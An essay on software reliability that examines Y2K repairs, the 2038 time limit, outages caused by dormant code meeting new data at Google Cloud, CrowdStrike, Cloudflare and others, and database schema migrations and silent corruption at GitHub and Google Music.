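A typical programme began with an inventory of everything that might use dates. The team then decided what to repair first, made the repairs, tested them with clocks set forward and made contingency plans for any faults it had missed.

Finding everything that might need repair was often the hardest part. The New York Review of Books explained before 2000 that the repair was simple in principle, but that date fields could be in many obscure places in a program. It was also nearly impossible to find out how many of the world's roughly 50 billion embedded chips, the small computers inside other equipment, would cause trouble.

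The tests and repairs caused failures of their own. In February 1999 a technician at the Peach Bottom nuclear power station in Pennsylvania meant to set the clock forward on a test computer but changed the clock on a live monitoring system. The station's computers crashed, and staff relied on manual equipment for about seven hours. On 31 December 1999 a patch meant to prevent Year 2000 faults crashed a ground station in Virginia, which stopped processing information from five spy satellites. Normal service resumed on 2 January.

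Estimates of the total cost vary widely. In *The Y2K scare*, the economist John Quiggin (2005) gives a worldwide figure of up to US$500 billion. He also cites an official estimate of A$12 billion for Australia but suspects it is too high, since the federal government's own programme cost A$544 million. The market research company IDC put American spending at $134 billion before 2000, plus $13 billion on fixing problems in 2000 and 2001. According to Barton in the New Zealand Herald, IDC also calculated that exaggerated fears had cost the world $70 billion.

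### Was the work needed?

One would expect a quiet New Year whether the repairs had worked or there had been little to repair. This difficulty is often called the preparedness paradox. In *The last word on Y2K*, Arthur (2000) tells of a medieval town that pays rat preventers a great deal of money and then complains that no rats came. There is nevertheless some evidence on whether the Year 2000 repairs were needed.

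Some Year 2000 faults appeared before the repairs were finished, which supports the case for making them. The US President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, quoted by Quiggin, cited surveys in which more than 70% of companies reported Year 2000 glitches before 1 January 2000. On 28 December 1999, about 10,000 card machines that the bank HSBC had issued to British shops stopped processing payments because they checked dates four working days ahead, into 2000.

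The most serious known failure was at the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield. Its software used blood-test results and the mother's age, weight and length of pregnancy to estimate the risk of Down's syndrome. In 2000 it began getting the age wrong. The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* reports that about 150 women received incorrect results and the error went undetected for four months. Four women told they were at low risk gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome, and two others had late abortions. The Independent's *Down's test anguish for 154 women after error* adds that no other British hospital used the software for this purpose, so nobody elsewhere was likely to notice the fault first.

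Quiggin argues that most of the money was wasted. Italy's official Year 2000 body first met in February 1999, yet Italy had no notable failures. Many small firms did little and reopened normally in January. *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise*, in the Irish Times, makes the same point about Russia, China and small African countries. Quiggin would have left most systems alone and repaired only those that failed, an approach known as "fix on failure".

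Quiggin also made a forecast that others could have checked in 1999. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year in 1999, so their accounting systems were already handling the new dates. The consultants Gartner expected 35% of all failures to happen in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since there were no reports of critical systems failing in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero, even if nobody did any more repairs. This is a good argument for stopping repairs in mid-1999, but a weaker one against starting them, because by then many organisations had been repairing their most important systems for years.

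Quiggin attributes the overspending to fear of blame. A manager who proposed waiting for failures could be sued if the decision went badly and had little to gain otherwise, while nobody sued a company for repairing too much. In *An echo of Y2K*, posted as John Q (2009), he added that decision-makers had relied on anecdotes and on consultants with an interest in the answer, without any serious scientific study.

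Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's Year 2000 commission, replied to IDC that countries such as Russia and Vietnam depended less on technology. Quiggin accepts this for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy. He adds that countries with older computers should have suffered more, because old programs were the most likely to contain two-digit years.

Another reply is that Italy and small firms benefited from repairs made elsewhere. A shop that bought an updated operating system or accounting package also got the supplier's repairs, even if the owner had never heard of the problem. Quiggin objects that this doesn't fit the official claim that every organisation had to check vast numbers of individual devices. He seems right about the devices, but his objection doesn't weaken the case for repairing widely used software.

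Italy also provides little evidence of what would have happened with no repairs, because Quiggin reports that Italians did repair critical systems, though critics thought they had done too little. Italy's quiet New Year therefore supports a programme limited to critical systems, which is close to what Quiggin recommends.

Fix on failure works only if somebody notices the failure. Quiggin makes an exception for a few essential systems that have to run continuously, such as an aeroplane's navigation. The Sheffield software would not have qualified for this exception, since a screening result can usually wait a day, but it needed repair in advance because its wrong results looked normal. A better rule would also require advance repair of systems that can do serious harm without any visible sign.

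Three kinds of observation could have separated the two explanations:

| Observation | If repairs prevented serious failures | If most repairs were unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired copies run past the date in a test | Many stop or give harmful results | Few do, and most faults are cosmetic |
| Similar firms using the same software, some repaired and some not | Unrepaired firms lose much more work | The difference is small |
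| Records of faults found during repairs | Many would have stopped essential work | Most would have printed a wrong date |

Hardly anyone collected such evidence systematically. The existing evidence supports repairing critical systems and shared software much more strongly than it supports checking every lift, fax machine and vending machine, which were on a British parliamentary list of equipment that might be affected.

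### The end of 32-bit time

Many computers store the time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970. Older systems keep this number in 32 bits, one of which shows whether it is positive or negative. The largest number that fits is 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647, which the count reaches at 03:14:07 UTC on 19 January 2038. One second later, the count typically jumps to −2,147,483,648, and the computer shows 13 December 1901.

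As with Year 2000 faults, software that calculates future dates fails earlier:

| How far ahead the software looks | When it first passes the limit |
|---|---|
| 1 billion seconds (about 31.7 years) | 13 May 2006 |
| 30 years | January 2008 |
| 20 years | January 2018 |
| 500 million seconds (about 15.8 years) | 17 March 2022 |
| 10 years | January 2028 |
| 1 year | January 2037 |

The web server AOLserver used a timeout of one billion seconds for database requests that were meant never to time out. In May 2006 the resulting deadline passed the 2038 limit and wrapped round to a date in the past, which crashed the software. Administrators fixed it by setting a shorter timeout. In March 2022 an Oracle login product began failing on some searches because it saved users' display preferences with an expiry date 500 million seconds ahead, which by then was also past the 2038 limit.

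As with leap-day bugs, a canary would not have caught either fault. But searching the code and configuration for long time limits could have found both, and the failure dates are easy to calculate.

The same 32-bit limit can affect numbers that are not times. At the start of 2022, email piled up on Microsoft Exchange servers because their malware scanner tried to convert an update's version number, 2201010001, to a signed 32-bit integer. The first two digits stood for the year, and any ten-digit number beginning with 22 is too large to fit.

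### Moving to 64 bits

A 64-bit count of seconds lasts about 292 billion years. Most 64-bit operating systems already use one, but a program running on them can still save a time in a 32-bit field. Older 32-bit systems need more work.

The Linux kernel has supported 64-bit time on 32-bit machines since version 5.6, released in 2020. The GNU C Library, which most Linux programs use to get the time, added an option for it in August 2021. Existing programs can use 64-bit time only after developers recompile them with that option turned on.

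Debian, a widely used version of Linux, switched almost its whole collection of packages to 64-bit time. Neowin's *Debian switches to 64-bit time completely to avoid Y2K38 disaster* reports that developers found the time variable in 6,429 packages. Phoronix's *Debian 64-bit time_t Transition Underway For Addressing Y2038 Problem On 32-bit Systems* reports that the change potentially affected more than 1,200 library packages, which contain code that other programs share.

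The developers could not safely try the change on one library at a time. A program built for the old format sets aside four bytes for a time, so a new library that writes eight overwrites whatever is stored in the next four. Rebuilding the libraries together with the programs that use them avoids this fault. Debian did this first in Experimental, a separate area for unfinished packages.

Debian 13 uses 64-bit time on every supported type of processor except i386, the old 32-bit PC type, which Debian keeps mainly to run old software (Debian, 2025). On the 32-bit ARM processors common in small devices, many libraries kept their names although their data format had changed. Programs from outside Debian may still load these libraries and corrupt data without warning, so Debian tells users to rebuild such programs and check for data loss.

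In 2022 the database MySQL extended several of its time functions past 2038, but that release kept the 2038 limit on TIMESTAMP columns. MariaDB, another database, extended its TIMESTAMP type in 2024 by no longer allowing negative values, which moves the limit to 7 February 2106. The upgrade is easy because existing tables keep their layout. Like windowing, it only postpones the problem, though for much longer.

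A disk's format also limits the file dates it can store. Linux's ext4 file system can record dates up to 2446 on disks formatted with large enough records, but only up to 2038 on disks with the old 128-byte records. The XFS file system has had an option since late 2020 that extends its range to 2486. Updating the operating system doesn't by itself change how an existing disk stores dates.

Embedded devices will probably cause the most trouble. In *Summary of the DebConf 2038 BoF*, McIntyre (2017) reports that Debian developers expected their own computers to be ready but expected failures in connected devices that nobody could rebuild or test. Quiggin considers it very unlikely that embedded devices depend critically on the correct date, because one that did would fail as soon as a battery change reset its clock. This argument is weaker for a modern security camera, which gets the time from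 the internet and checks certificates. If its clock jumps to 1901, it will reject every certificate as not yet valid. If the manufacturer has stopped issuing updates, the owner may have to replace the camera.

### Judging a programme whose success is invisible

A team preparing for 2038 can collect the evidence that Year 2000 programmes mostly lacked. The cheapest method is to record, for each fault found, what would have happened without the repair and how soon anyone would have noticed. A bare count of faults is misleading, especially if contractors earn more by finding more of them, because it treats a wrong year in a page footer the same as a wrong medical result.

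The team can also keep unrepaired copies of a random sample of programs in an isolated test environment. It should draw the sample before anyone inspects the programs, so that nobody can pick the easy ones, then run the copies past the date with realistic data. Suppose a company tests 100 of its 2,000 programs this way. Twelve show a fault, and in two of those the fault would have stopped essential work or harmed someone. The best estimate is that without repairs, 240 of the company's programs would have had a fault, including 40 with a serious one.

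The second figure is very uncertain. With two serious faults in a sample of 100, the true number among 2,000 programs could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 140. Even if the sample had no serious faults, the 2,000 programs could still contain as many as about 60. The company should therefore test its most critical programs individually and use the sample to decide how much to spend on the rest.

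Tests on an isolated copy can also miss failures that spread between systems, as the leap-day failure did in Azure, so some tests should include several connected programs. The team should run the sample early enough for the result to change the budget.

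## Code that fails only when later data reaches it

Some faults stay dormant until a particular piece of data reaches the code. An engineer can look up when a 32-bit clock will run out, but nobody knows when this data will arrive. Until it does, the faulty code can pass every stage of a rollout because no server runs it.

### Why every stage passes

Most programs contain branches that run only under certain conditions. A shop's checkout might have a branch for orders paid with a gift card. If the shop does not sell gift cards yet, the team can release that branch to a canary, then to half the servers, then to all of them, and a bug in it will not raise the error rate. The branch will first run when a customer pays with a gift card, and by then the code will be on every server.

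A longer bake time helps catch faults triggered by rare data. Suppose one order in a million triggers a fault and the canary handles 50 orders a minute. In an hour it handles 3,000 orders, so its chance of hitting the fault is about 0.3%. For a 95% chance it would need about three million orders, which takes about six weeks. But if the triggering data won't exist until next month's product launch, the canary cannot encounter it before then.

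The new data is therefore itself a change, and it often spreads much faster than the code did. Many companies, like Cloudflare in 2025, release code in stages but send settings, policies and detection rules everywhere within seconds. They usually have a reason for this speed. For example, a customer who blocks an attacker wants the block to apply everywhere immediately.

The delay between release and failure also slows the repair. Engineers tend to suspect the latest release, but the faulty code may be weeks or years old. The data that triggered the failure may not appear in the release log.

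### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

*Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (Ventrata, 2025) reproduces in full Google's incident report on an outage of this kind. Before a Google Cloud service handles a program's request, Google checks the program's permissions and its quota, the limit on how much a customer may use. A program called Service Control does part of this checking. Each region runs its own copy of Service Control with its own database, which should keep a fault inside one region. But quotas apply worldwide, so Google copies policy data to all the regional databases almost instantly.

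1. On 29 May, Google added new quota checks to Service Control and released them region by region. The new code needed a certain kind of policy change to set it off. Nobody made one during the rollout, so the code never ran.

2. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with unintended blank fields entered the databases. Within seconds it was in every region.

3. Service Control read the policy and tried to use a value that was not there. The new code had no instructions for that case, so the program crashed. It then went into a crash loop, restarting and crashing again, in every region.

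4. Engineers were investigating within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. The developers had included an off switch for the new checks, which Google calls a "red button". It was ready after about 25 minutes and in place everywhere within 40, and the smaller regions began to recover first.

5. In some larger regions, such as us-central1, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all had to read. Engineers slowed the restarts and moved some of the load to other databases. Recovery there took up to 2 hours 40 minutes.

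Customers had a similar wait. GitLab's *Incident Review* (2025) reports that the outage affected the company's software-development services for 2 hours 56 minutes. Google's public status page was also down, which delayed its first notice until about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers got no warning from their own monitoring because it also ran on Google Cloud.

Google says a feature flag would have exposed the fault in its test environment. With a flag, engineers can turn on new code one region and one project at a time, starting with Google's internal projects. This would have worked only if somebody had also entered a policy of the new kind while the flag was on in only a few places. If Google had turned the flag on everywhere before writing such a policy, the flag rollout would have passed every stage, as the code rollout did, because there was no policy to trigger the fault.

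### Similar outages at other companies

In 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of code it had stopped using nine years earlier. The US securities regulator's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), explains that Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router's servers still contained a disused feature called Power Peg. A function counted completed trades and stopped Power Peg once an order was filled. Knight moved that function in 2005 and did not retest Power Peg afterwards.

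In July 2012 Knight replaced its Power Peg code with code for a new stock exchange programme and reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. Knight installed the new code in stages over several days, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. When the programme opened on 1 August, orders carrying the flag activated Power Peg on that server. Its count of filled shares no longer worked, so it kept trading, and 212 customer orders produced four million trades in about 45 minutes.

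Staff then rolled back the new code on the seven servers where it was working. This made matters worse, because the flag now activated Power Peg on those servers too. Staff had also missed 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled", which an internal system sent before the market opened. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

A fault lay dormant for less than a month at Fastly, which delivers other companies' websites from servers around the world. In *Summary of June 8 outage*, Rockwell, a Fastly executive, says the company began releasing the faulty software on 12 May 2021. On 8 June, a customer's valid settings change triggered the fault, and 85% of Fastly's network began returning errors. Monitoring detected the errors within a minute, but engineers took 40 minutes to trace them to that customer's settings.

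CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is security software that runs in the Windows kernel, where a crash can take down the whole computer. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company released the sensor itself in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind. The detection rules that the sensor reads did not go through those stages.

Version 7.11 of CrowdStrike's sensor, from February 2024, had a definition file listing 21 fields for one type of rule, but the code supplied only 20 values. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the test rules had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. Even the stress test could not reveal the fault, because it used a rule that matched every possible value.

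CrowdStrike released four rules of this type in March and April without problems, and cites that as one reason it trusted later ones. But none of the four used the 21st field, so their success was no better as evidence than that of the earlier phases of Rogers's network upgrade. On 19 July, a new rule looked for a specific value in that field. The program that checked rules before release compared the rule with the definition file, which listed 21 fields, and approved it. The sensor then read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

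Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that CrowdStrike's update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but the affected computers already had it on disk. Because the sensor starts early when Windows boots, a computer could crash again before it received a corrected file. About 99% of sensors were back online ten days later.

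Cloudflare's outage on 18 November 2025 began with a file generated by its own systems. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, explains that the company's bot detection uses a list of features, the traits a model uses to judge whether a request comes from a person. Cloudflare rebuilt the list every five minutes and sent it to all its servers. The list normally had about 60 features, and the software could hold at most 200. After a change to database permissions, the query that built the list also returned duplicates from a second set of tables, which pushed the list past 200 entries and crashed the software. Prince says the file doubled, but it must have more than tripled to exceed the limit.

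Cloudflare applied the permission change gradually, to one part of the database cluster at a time. This did not help, because whichever part ran the query supplied the file for the entire network. Cloudflare's servers received good and bad files in turn, so the network failed, recovered and failed again. The team at first suspected an attack. The cause would have been much easier to see if half the servers had kept the old file.

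According to Cloudflare (2025), the failure on 5 December began when engineers turned off an internal testing tool. They were raising a memory limit in stages to protect customers from a newly discovered security hole, and the tool could not handle the higher limit. The switch they used to turn it off took effect on every server within seconds. They had used the switch before, but never on this type of rule. The software skipped the rule as intended, then failed when it looked for the rule's results, which did not exist.

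Rewriting old code removes some dormant faults and can add others. The December fault was in Cloudflare's older traffic software, and the newer replacement handled the same switch correctly. In November, the newer software returned errors, while the older software kept serving traffic with wrong bot scores.

| Outage | Dormant fault | Trigger | Time between | Reach | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
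| Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 | Disused trading code with no working stop | Orders carrying a reused flag | About 7 years | One of eight servers, then the other seven; 154 stocks | About 45 minutes |
| Fastly, 8 June 2021 | Bug in a new software version | One customer's valid settings | 27 days | 85% of the network | 49 minutes until 95% was normal |
| CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | 20 values supplied for 21 fields | A rule that read the 21st field | Nearly 5 months | 8.5 million Windows devices | File live for 78 minutes; some repairs took days |
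| Google Cloud, 12 June 2025 | No handling of blank fields | A policy with blank fields | 14 days | Every region | 40 minutes to switch off; up to 2 hours 40 minutes to recover |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | Crash when a list exceeded 200 entries | A list with duplicates | Unknown | Most core traffic | About 3 hours; some services over 5 |
| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | Off switch that failed on one type of rule | First use on that type | "Many years" | 28% of the HTTP traffic that Cloudflare serves | 25 minutes |

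### Finding the fault while few users depend on the code

A team can put new code behind a feature flag, turn it on in a test system and then for a few internal accounts, and send it the data it is meant to handle. Sending that data is easy to forget, so the program should count how often the new code runs. If the count is still zero, the code has not been tested at that stage and the team should not widen the release. Each flag needs a name never used before, and the team should remove retired code from the servers. The SEC adds that a simple second check of the installation could have found the server that Knight's technician missed.

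The next step is to release data and settings in stages, as code is. Google now plans to do this even for quotas, which it had wanted to be the same everywhere at all times. The stages can be fairly short, because many of these faults show as soon as the data arrives. Fastly's monitoring took one minute to detect its fault, and a Cloudflare test detected the November fault in three. Holding each change at one location for five minutes would probably have kept both outages small, if that location had enough traffic to trigger the fault.

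An emergency bypass of the rollout stages is a weak point. Microsoft describes an incident at Azure Front Door, its website delivery service, in which a manual override let through a faulty configuration that the protection system had blocked. This reduced availability, mainly in Europe and Africa.

Before any data goes out, the team should test the code with malformed values. For each field, the test can omit the value, leave it blank, make it far too long or give it the wrong type. For a list, it can add duplicates and exceed the maximum length. A program can generate thousands of such inputs, a method called fuzzing. CrowdStrike adopted fuzzing for its rules after the outage, and now also tests every field with a specific value as well as a wildcard. A blank field is among the first inputs anyone would try, so such testing should have found Google's fault before 29 May.

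The program that uses the data should also check it on arrival. CrowdStrike's checker ran in the cloud and was designed for a sensor that supplied all 21 values. A check inside the sensor could have compared the rule with the number of values present, and CrowdStrike added one within a week. Cloudflare had trusted files from its own systems more than input from customers, but after November it decided to check both equally strictly.

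Microsoft runs a separate process, which it calls a "Food Taster", on each Azure Front Door server. This process loads every new configuration first, so that a bad configuration crashes only this process. The Food Taster cannot detect a configuration that causes harm only after a delay, and Azure had already had an outage of that kind.

### When bad data gets through

A program that receives unusable data needs an alternative to crashing, and three are common. It can fail stale, by continuing to use the last data that worked; fail open, by letting requests through without the check that needed the data; or fail closed, by refusing the requests.

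Failing stale is usually the best choice when a recent copy of the data exists. Bot detection, for example, works nearly as well with a five-minute-old list as with a new one. The program needs an alarm on the age of the data, or it may keep using an old copy for months without anyone noticing that updates have stopped.

Whether a system should fail open or closed depends on which error does more harm. Google wants Service Control to fail open, since letting some customers exceed their quotas for an hour is better than refusing everyone. Knight's router should have failed closed. It had no control that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones, and even a crude one would have detected that millions of orders were going out for the 212 received.

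A careless default can make software that appears to fail open behave as if it had failed closed. During the November outage, Cloudflare's older software kept running without the feature list and gave every request a bot score of zero. Because zero meant "bot", customers who had told Cloudflare to block bots turned away real visitors.

The saved copy can also be bad. InfoQ (2025) reports that Azure Front Door had a worldwide outage of nearly nine hours in October 2025. Microsoft had released a faulty configuration in stages, and every health check passed because the servers did not fail until later. By then the system had saved it as its "last known good" copy. A safer system would keep several older copies and mark one as good only after servers have run on it for a day or so and restarted with it at least once.

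If the data is hard to withdraw, an off switch can disable the code that reads it. Google's switch meant its engineers didn't have to write a repair during the outage, but 40 minutes is slow compared with the seconds in which the bad policy spread. Cloudflare's switch was fast enough, but its speed is also why the December fault hit every vulnerable server at once. A team should therefore test a switch on each kind of code it can disable, including combinations that seem unlikely. When the change isn't urgent, as with turning off Cloudflare's testing tool, the team can also use the switch in stages.

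The last risk comes from many copies of a program restarting at once. Suppose 6,000 copies restart together and each has to read from a database that can answer 100 requests a second. If they all send their requests immediately, most will time out and start again, as EC2's lease renewals did after the DynamoDB outage. Spreading the first requests at random over two minutes reduces the load to about 50 a second, which the database can handle.

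Service Control lacked randomised exponential backoff, the usual method for spreading out retries. With this method, each copy waits a random time after a failed attempt, for example up to one second at first, then up to two, then up to four. The doubling reduces the load even if nobody knows how much the database can handle. The randomness matters just as much, because copies that all waited exactly two seconds would all retry at the same moment again.

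People can also cause a surge. After Cloudflare replaced the bad file in November, a backlog of people trying to log in overwhelmed its customer dashboard for most of an hour.

### What Cloudflare changed

Cloudflare announced on 1 May 2026 that it had completed Code Orange, the programme it started after the two outages. Previously, teams that wanted to release a setting in steps had to do much of the work themselves, so practice varied. Cloudflare says the main new tool, Snapstone, bundles a configuration change into a package, releases it gradually, monitors server health and automatically reverts the change if something goes wrong. Teams decide what to put in a package, such as a data file like the one involved in the November outage or a switch like the one involved in December's. They can also add other kinds of risky settings as they discover them.

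The company has also changed how its software handles unreadable data. If bot detection can't read a new list, it now keeps the previous one, or lets traffic through if there is none. Some services run as separate copies for different groups of customers. One of these, Workers, runs customers' own programs, and its new versions go first to the copy for free customers. Updates reach the most critical groups last and more slowly.

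The Codex, a set of written engineering rules, is now mandatory. One rule bans `.unwrap()`, the Rust method that crashed the software in November, from nearly all code outside tests. An AI system reviews code against the rules and sends anything doubtful to a person. This should stop engineers from repeating known mistakes, but the rules can only cover mistakes that someone has already made or foreseen.

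Cloudflare says that the November file would now fail at an early stage, after affecting only a small percentage of traffic. This is plausible because the file crashed the software as soon as it arrived. Snapstone would be less useful against a delayed failure like the one at Azure Front Door. Data that changes often also remains a practical problem under the programme. If a new list appears every five minutes and takes half an hour to roll out, six versions are rolling out at once, and it is harder to tell which one caused a fault. The team can send updates less often or shorten the stages, but for bot detection either choice gives attackers slightly more opportunity.

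### Valid combinations that nobody tried

The Fastly customer's settings were valid, so checks for malformed data would not have helped. The fault occurred only with a particular configuration under particular circumstances, and Fastly had not tested that combination.

Testing every combination of settings is impractical for any large service. Ten settings that can each be on or off give 1,024 combinations, and 30 give more than a billion. Testers can instead choose a small set of tests that covers every pair of settings in all four states (both on, both off, and each on without the other). For 30 settings, eight tests are enough. These tests find faults that depend on two settings, but will probably miss one that occurs only when five settings are each in a particular state.

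A company can also run new software against copies of all its customers' current settings before release. This tests odd combinations that a tester might never think of, but it misses those that a customer first chooses after the release, as one did at Fastly.

The remaining option is to limit how far such a combination can reach. Running separate copies of the software for different groups of customers, as Cloudflare does for Workers, would keep one customer's settings from taking down all the others. Holding a new setting briefly at one location would also help, but customers would have to accept the delay. Cloudflare (2025) promised them that a new setting would apply worldwide in seconds, and the stages it describes in 2026 are for its own internal changes. A two-minute delay seems minor for someone changing a website's layout, but not for someone trying to block an attack.

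## Schema migrations and slow data corruption

A release that writes wrong data may cause no errors, unlike dormant code, which often crashes as soon as the triggering data reaches it and so alerts engineers to the problem. The wrong data builds up in the database and stays there after a rollback.

### Why a shared database defeats a canary

A schema defines a database's tables, the columns in each table, and the rules for what a column may contain. Two versions of a service can run side by side, but they normally share one database and therefore one schema. If engineers rename a column for the canary, every other server's queries to that column fail because they still use the old name.

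The two versions also share the same data. Suppose the old version of a shop's software stores prices in euros and the new version stores them in cents. The canary handles 50 orders a minute and saves a €20 order as 2,000. When an old server reads that row to print the invoice, it bills the customer €2,000. Neither server reports an error. After an hour the database contains 3,000 such rows, and rolling back the canary makes the problem slightly worse, because every server then reads those prices as euros.

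The team could stop the service and change the program and the database together. Hodgson (2023) calls this a "big bang" change in *Expand/Contract* and notes that it requires downtime. It is also hard to reverse, because the team has to convert the data back before the old program can run.

### Changing one column

The expand-and-contract method avoids the shutdown by splitting the change into steps that the old and new versions can both work with. Packt's *Parallel Change (Or Expand, Migrate, and Contract)* traces it to a 2010 talk by Joshua Kerievsky. Microsoft's *Advocating for Uptime* (2026) gives the example of a team that wants to replace the Name column in a table of users with FirstName and LastName. The steps below follow Microsoft's, with an added comparison before the program starts reading the new columns.

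1. Add the two new columns and leave them empty. The old program carries on using Name. If the change blocks the table while it runs, requests soon start to time out. To undo this step, the team removes the empty columns.

2. Release a version that writes all three columns but still reads only Name. A canary may miss a mistake here. Microsoft's own sample code builds Name from the stored first and last names before it assigns the new ones. Those columns are still empty for existing users, so a user who edited her name would get a blank one, and the database would accept it. If the double write is correct, a rollback of the program is enough, because Name is up to date. With this mistake, the team would also have to rebuild the blank names from the new columns.

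3. Backfill the new columns, which means filling them in for existing rows. A single command for the whole table could lock it for a long time, so Microsoft updates 1,000 rows at a time. For 50 million users, at two batches a second, that takes about seven hours. Microsoft's sample repeats until no row has an empty new column, so a single user without a Name would keep it running forever, updating the same row. The team can stop the backfill, empty the new columns and start again, because Name still holds every full name.

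4. Compare the columns. A program joins each first and last name and checks the result against Name. This can find rows that the backfill should not have skipped. During step 2, a new server may have written all three columns for a user, and an old server may then have changed only Name. The new columns are out of date but not empty, so the backfill leaves them alone. The comparison cannot find a name split in the wrong place. Microsoft's simple rule would store Mary Ann Jones as "Mary" and "Ann Jones", which still join to the right full name, so somebody has to look at a sample. This step changes no data and needs no undoing.

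5. Switch reads to the new columns, using a canary or a feature flag. Mistakes appear as wrong names on pages and in complaints, often without any errors. The team can switch back at once, because the program still keeps Name up to date.

6. Stop writing Name. Forgotten reports and scripts that read it now get old names without any warning. If the database requires a value in Name, creating new users fails immediately, as a reader of Microsoft's article pointed out. A rollback of the program is no longer enough. The team also has to rebuild Name from the new columns for every row that has changed since this step.

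7. Drop Name. **From here on, getting the original column back requires a backup.** If somebody made the backup after step 6, it has the old name of anyone who changed theirs in between.

Microsoft recommends leaving the unused column in place for a while before dropping it. Keeping it has little downside, so it makes sense to wait through at least one quarter-end, when rarely used reports run.

The backfill and the final drop have both caused outages at GitHub, which hosts software projects. In July 2026, its engineers cancelled a backfill that was producing errors. GitHub's *Incident with Pull Requests* (2026) explains that they had misunderstood the effect of cancelling, which deleted a table that the database's routing settings still referred to. For 45 minutes, users could not open pull requests, which are proposals to change a project's code. The fault affected 113,930 attempts.

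GitHub (2025) also dropped columns too early twice in one month. Its own code no longer used them directly, but the library that generates its database queries still included them. On 5 August 2025, the errors affected up to 4% of web and API traffic. GitHub configured the library to ignore the column, but this fix missed some smaller environments, which caused a second, smaller outage. On 27 August, the same mistake on another table caused an average of 36% of requests to Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, to fail. GitHub then blocked all column drops until it had better safeguards. A team can avoid this by releasing the "ignore" setting before dropping the column. That release can go through a canary and is easy to roll back while the column still exists.

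An expansion also has to include every copy of the column. GitHub had moved a table of review comments to 64-bit row numbers, but a lookup table for those rows still had a signed 32-bit limit. On 6 May 2026 the row numbers passed that limit, and nearly every attempt to start a new review thread failed for almost four hours (GitHub, 2026). An earlier GitHub outage lasted nearly ten hours after another 32-bit column reached its limit (GitHub, 2021).

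### Locks and lagging copies

Even a correct schema change can take down a busy database. The database usually has to lock a table briefly to alter it, which blocks other queries. If a long reporting query is already reading the table, the change waits for it to finish, and later queries wait behind the change. An alteration that needs one second can therefore block the table for several minutes. Engineers can limit the wait to a few seconds and retry the change later if it times out.

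Large services typically write to one primary database and spread reads across replicas, which apply the primary's changes after a short delay called replication lag. In February 2026, some GitHub logins failed because replicas fell behind at peak load and returned inconsistent results for login tokens (GitHub, 2026). A backfill increases the lag because every replica has to apply millions of extra writes.

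On 27 November 2021, GitHub was finishing a schema change on a large table. Such changes often take weeks at GitHub and end by renaming the updated table to replace the original (GitHub, 2021). This time, the renaming caused a deadlock on many of the replicas, meaning that processes waited for one another and none could continue. Those replicas crashed, and the remaining ones could not handle all the traffic.

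GitHub added replicas that it normally used for backups and analysis, but there were still too few. Crashed replicas recovered, received traffic and crashed again. Engineers then kept traffic away from the broken replicas until the renaming had finished, accepting a longer outage to protect the data. The outage lasted 2 hours 50 minutes. Writes worked throughout, and GitHub found no corrupted data.

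The renaming happened once, at the end, so weeks of trouble-free copying had not tested it. GitHub planned to address this by splitting the database into shards, separate databases that each hold part of the data, so that it could try a migration on one shard first. That shard would serve as a canary for a schema change if it were busy enough to reveal problems that depend on load. The work takes years, and in its report for August 2026, GitHub (2026) still listed its shared databases among the next month's tasks.

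Load can also make a migration fail after it has run well for hours. On 4 May 2026, one of GitHub's migrations used up the database's connections as traffic rose towards the weekly peak. Engineers ended the outage by pausing the migration, and GitHub is adding a control that will pause migrations automatically when the database is under strain. Three days later, another large migration caused lag on some replicas that no users were reading from. A safeguard reacted to the lag by slowing writes, and for two hours Copilot agents started late or not at all on pull requests. The safeguard worked as designed, but it should probably have treated these replicas differently from ones with users.

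### Damage without errors

On 23 April 2026, GitHub's merge queue began removing changes that customers had already merged. The queue adds approved pull requests to a project in order. If it merged several as a group and the project used "squash" merging, which condenses each pull request into a single change, later merges could remove what earlier ones had added. GitHub (2026) counted 2,092 affected pull requests in 658 projects.

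The wrong merges began at 16:05 UTC, according to GitHub's *Incident with Pull Requests* (2026), and the first public notice came at 19:50. The Stack reports that GitHub's alerts did not detect the fault and that customers reported it. The original changes were all still in storage, but GitHub could not safely repair every project automatically, presumably because developers had added new work on top of the wrong merges.

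*Data Integrity*, a chapter in Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering*, reports on a study of 19 data recoveries at the company. Software bugs that deleted data or broke the links between records caused the most common user-visible losses. The hardest cases involved slow corruption or deletion that Google discovered weeks to months after releasing the bug. The study could include only damage that someone eventually noticed, so it doesn't measure undetected damage.

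One such case occurred in 2012 at Google Music, which stored songs that users had bought or uploaded. After users deleted tracks, a program erased the data to protect their privacy. On 6 February, Google first ran a redesigned version of this program. It removed records describing the tracks. Nothing seemed wrong, so Google let a second stage remove the audio.

On 6 March, 29 days later, a user reported that the player was skipping songs. Google first investigated this as a streaming problem. The next day an engineer found that the record for one song had lost its link to the audio, and traced the loss to the deletion program. By 8 March, Google had found that the program had wrongly removed about 600,000 audio references, affecting 21,000 users. The cause was a timing fault between the program's stages. It affected only some of the data, so most deletions were correct.

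Google found 436,223 of the tracks on backup tapes and had to fetch more than 5,000 tapes by truck. A contractor left 1,862 tapes out of the first delivery, and 17 were faulty. All the tracks on tape were back on 13 March. The program had deleted the other tracks, about 161,000, before Google could back them up. Most of these came from Google's store, which still had copies, and Google sent affected users' devices a command to upload the rest again.

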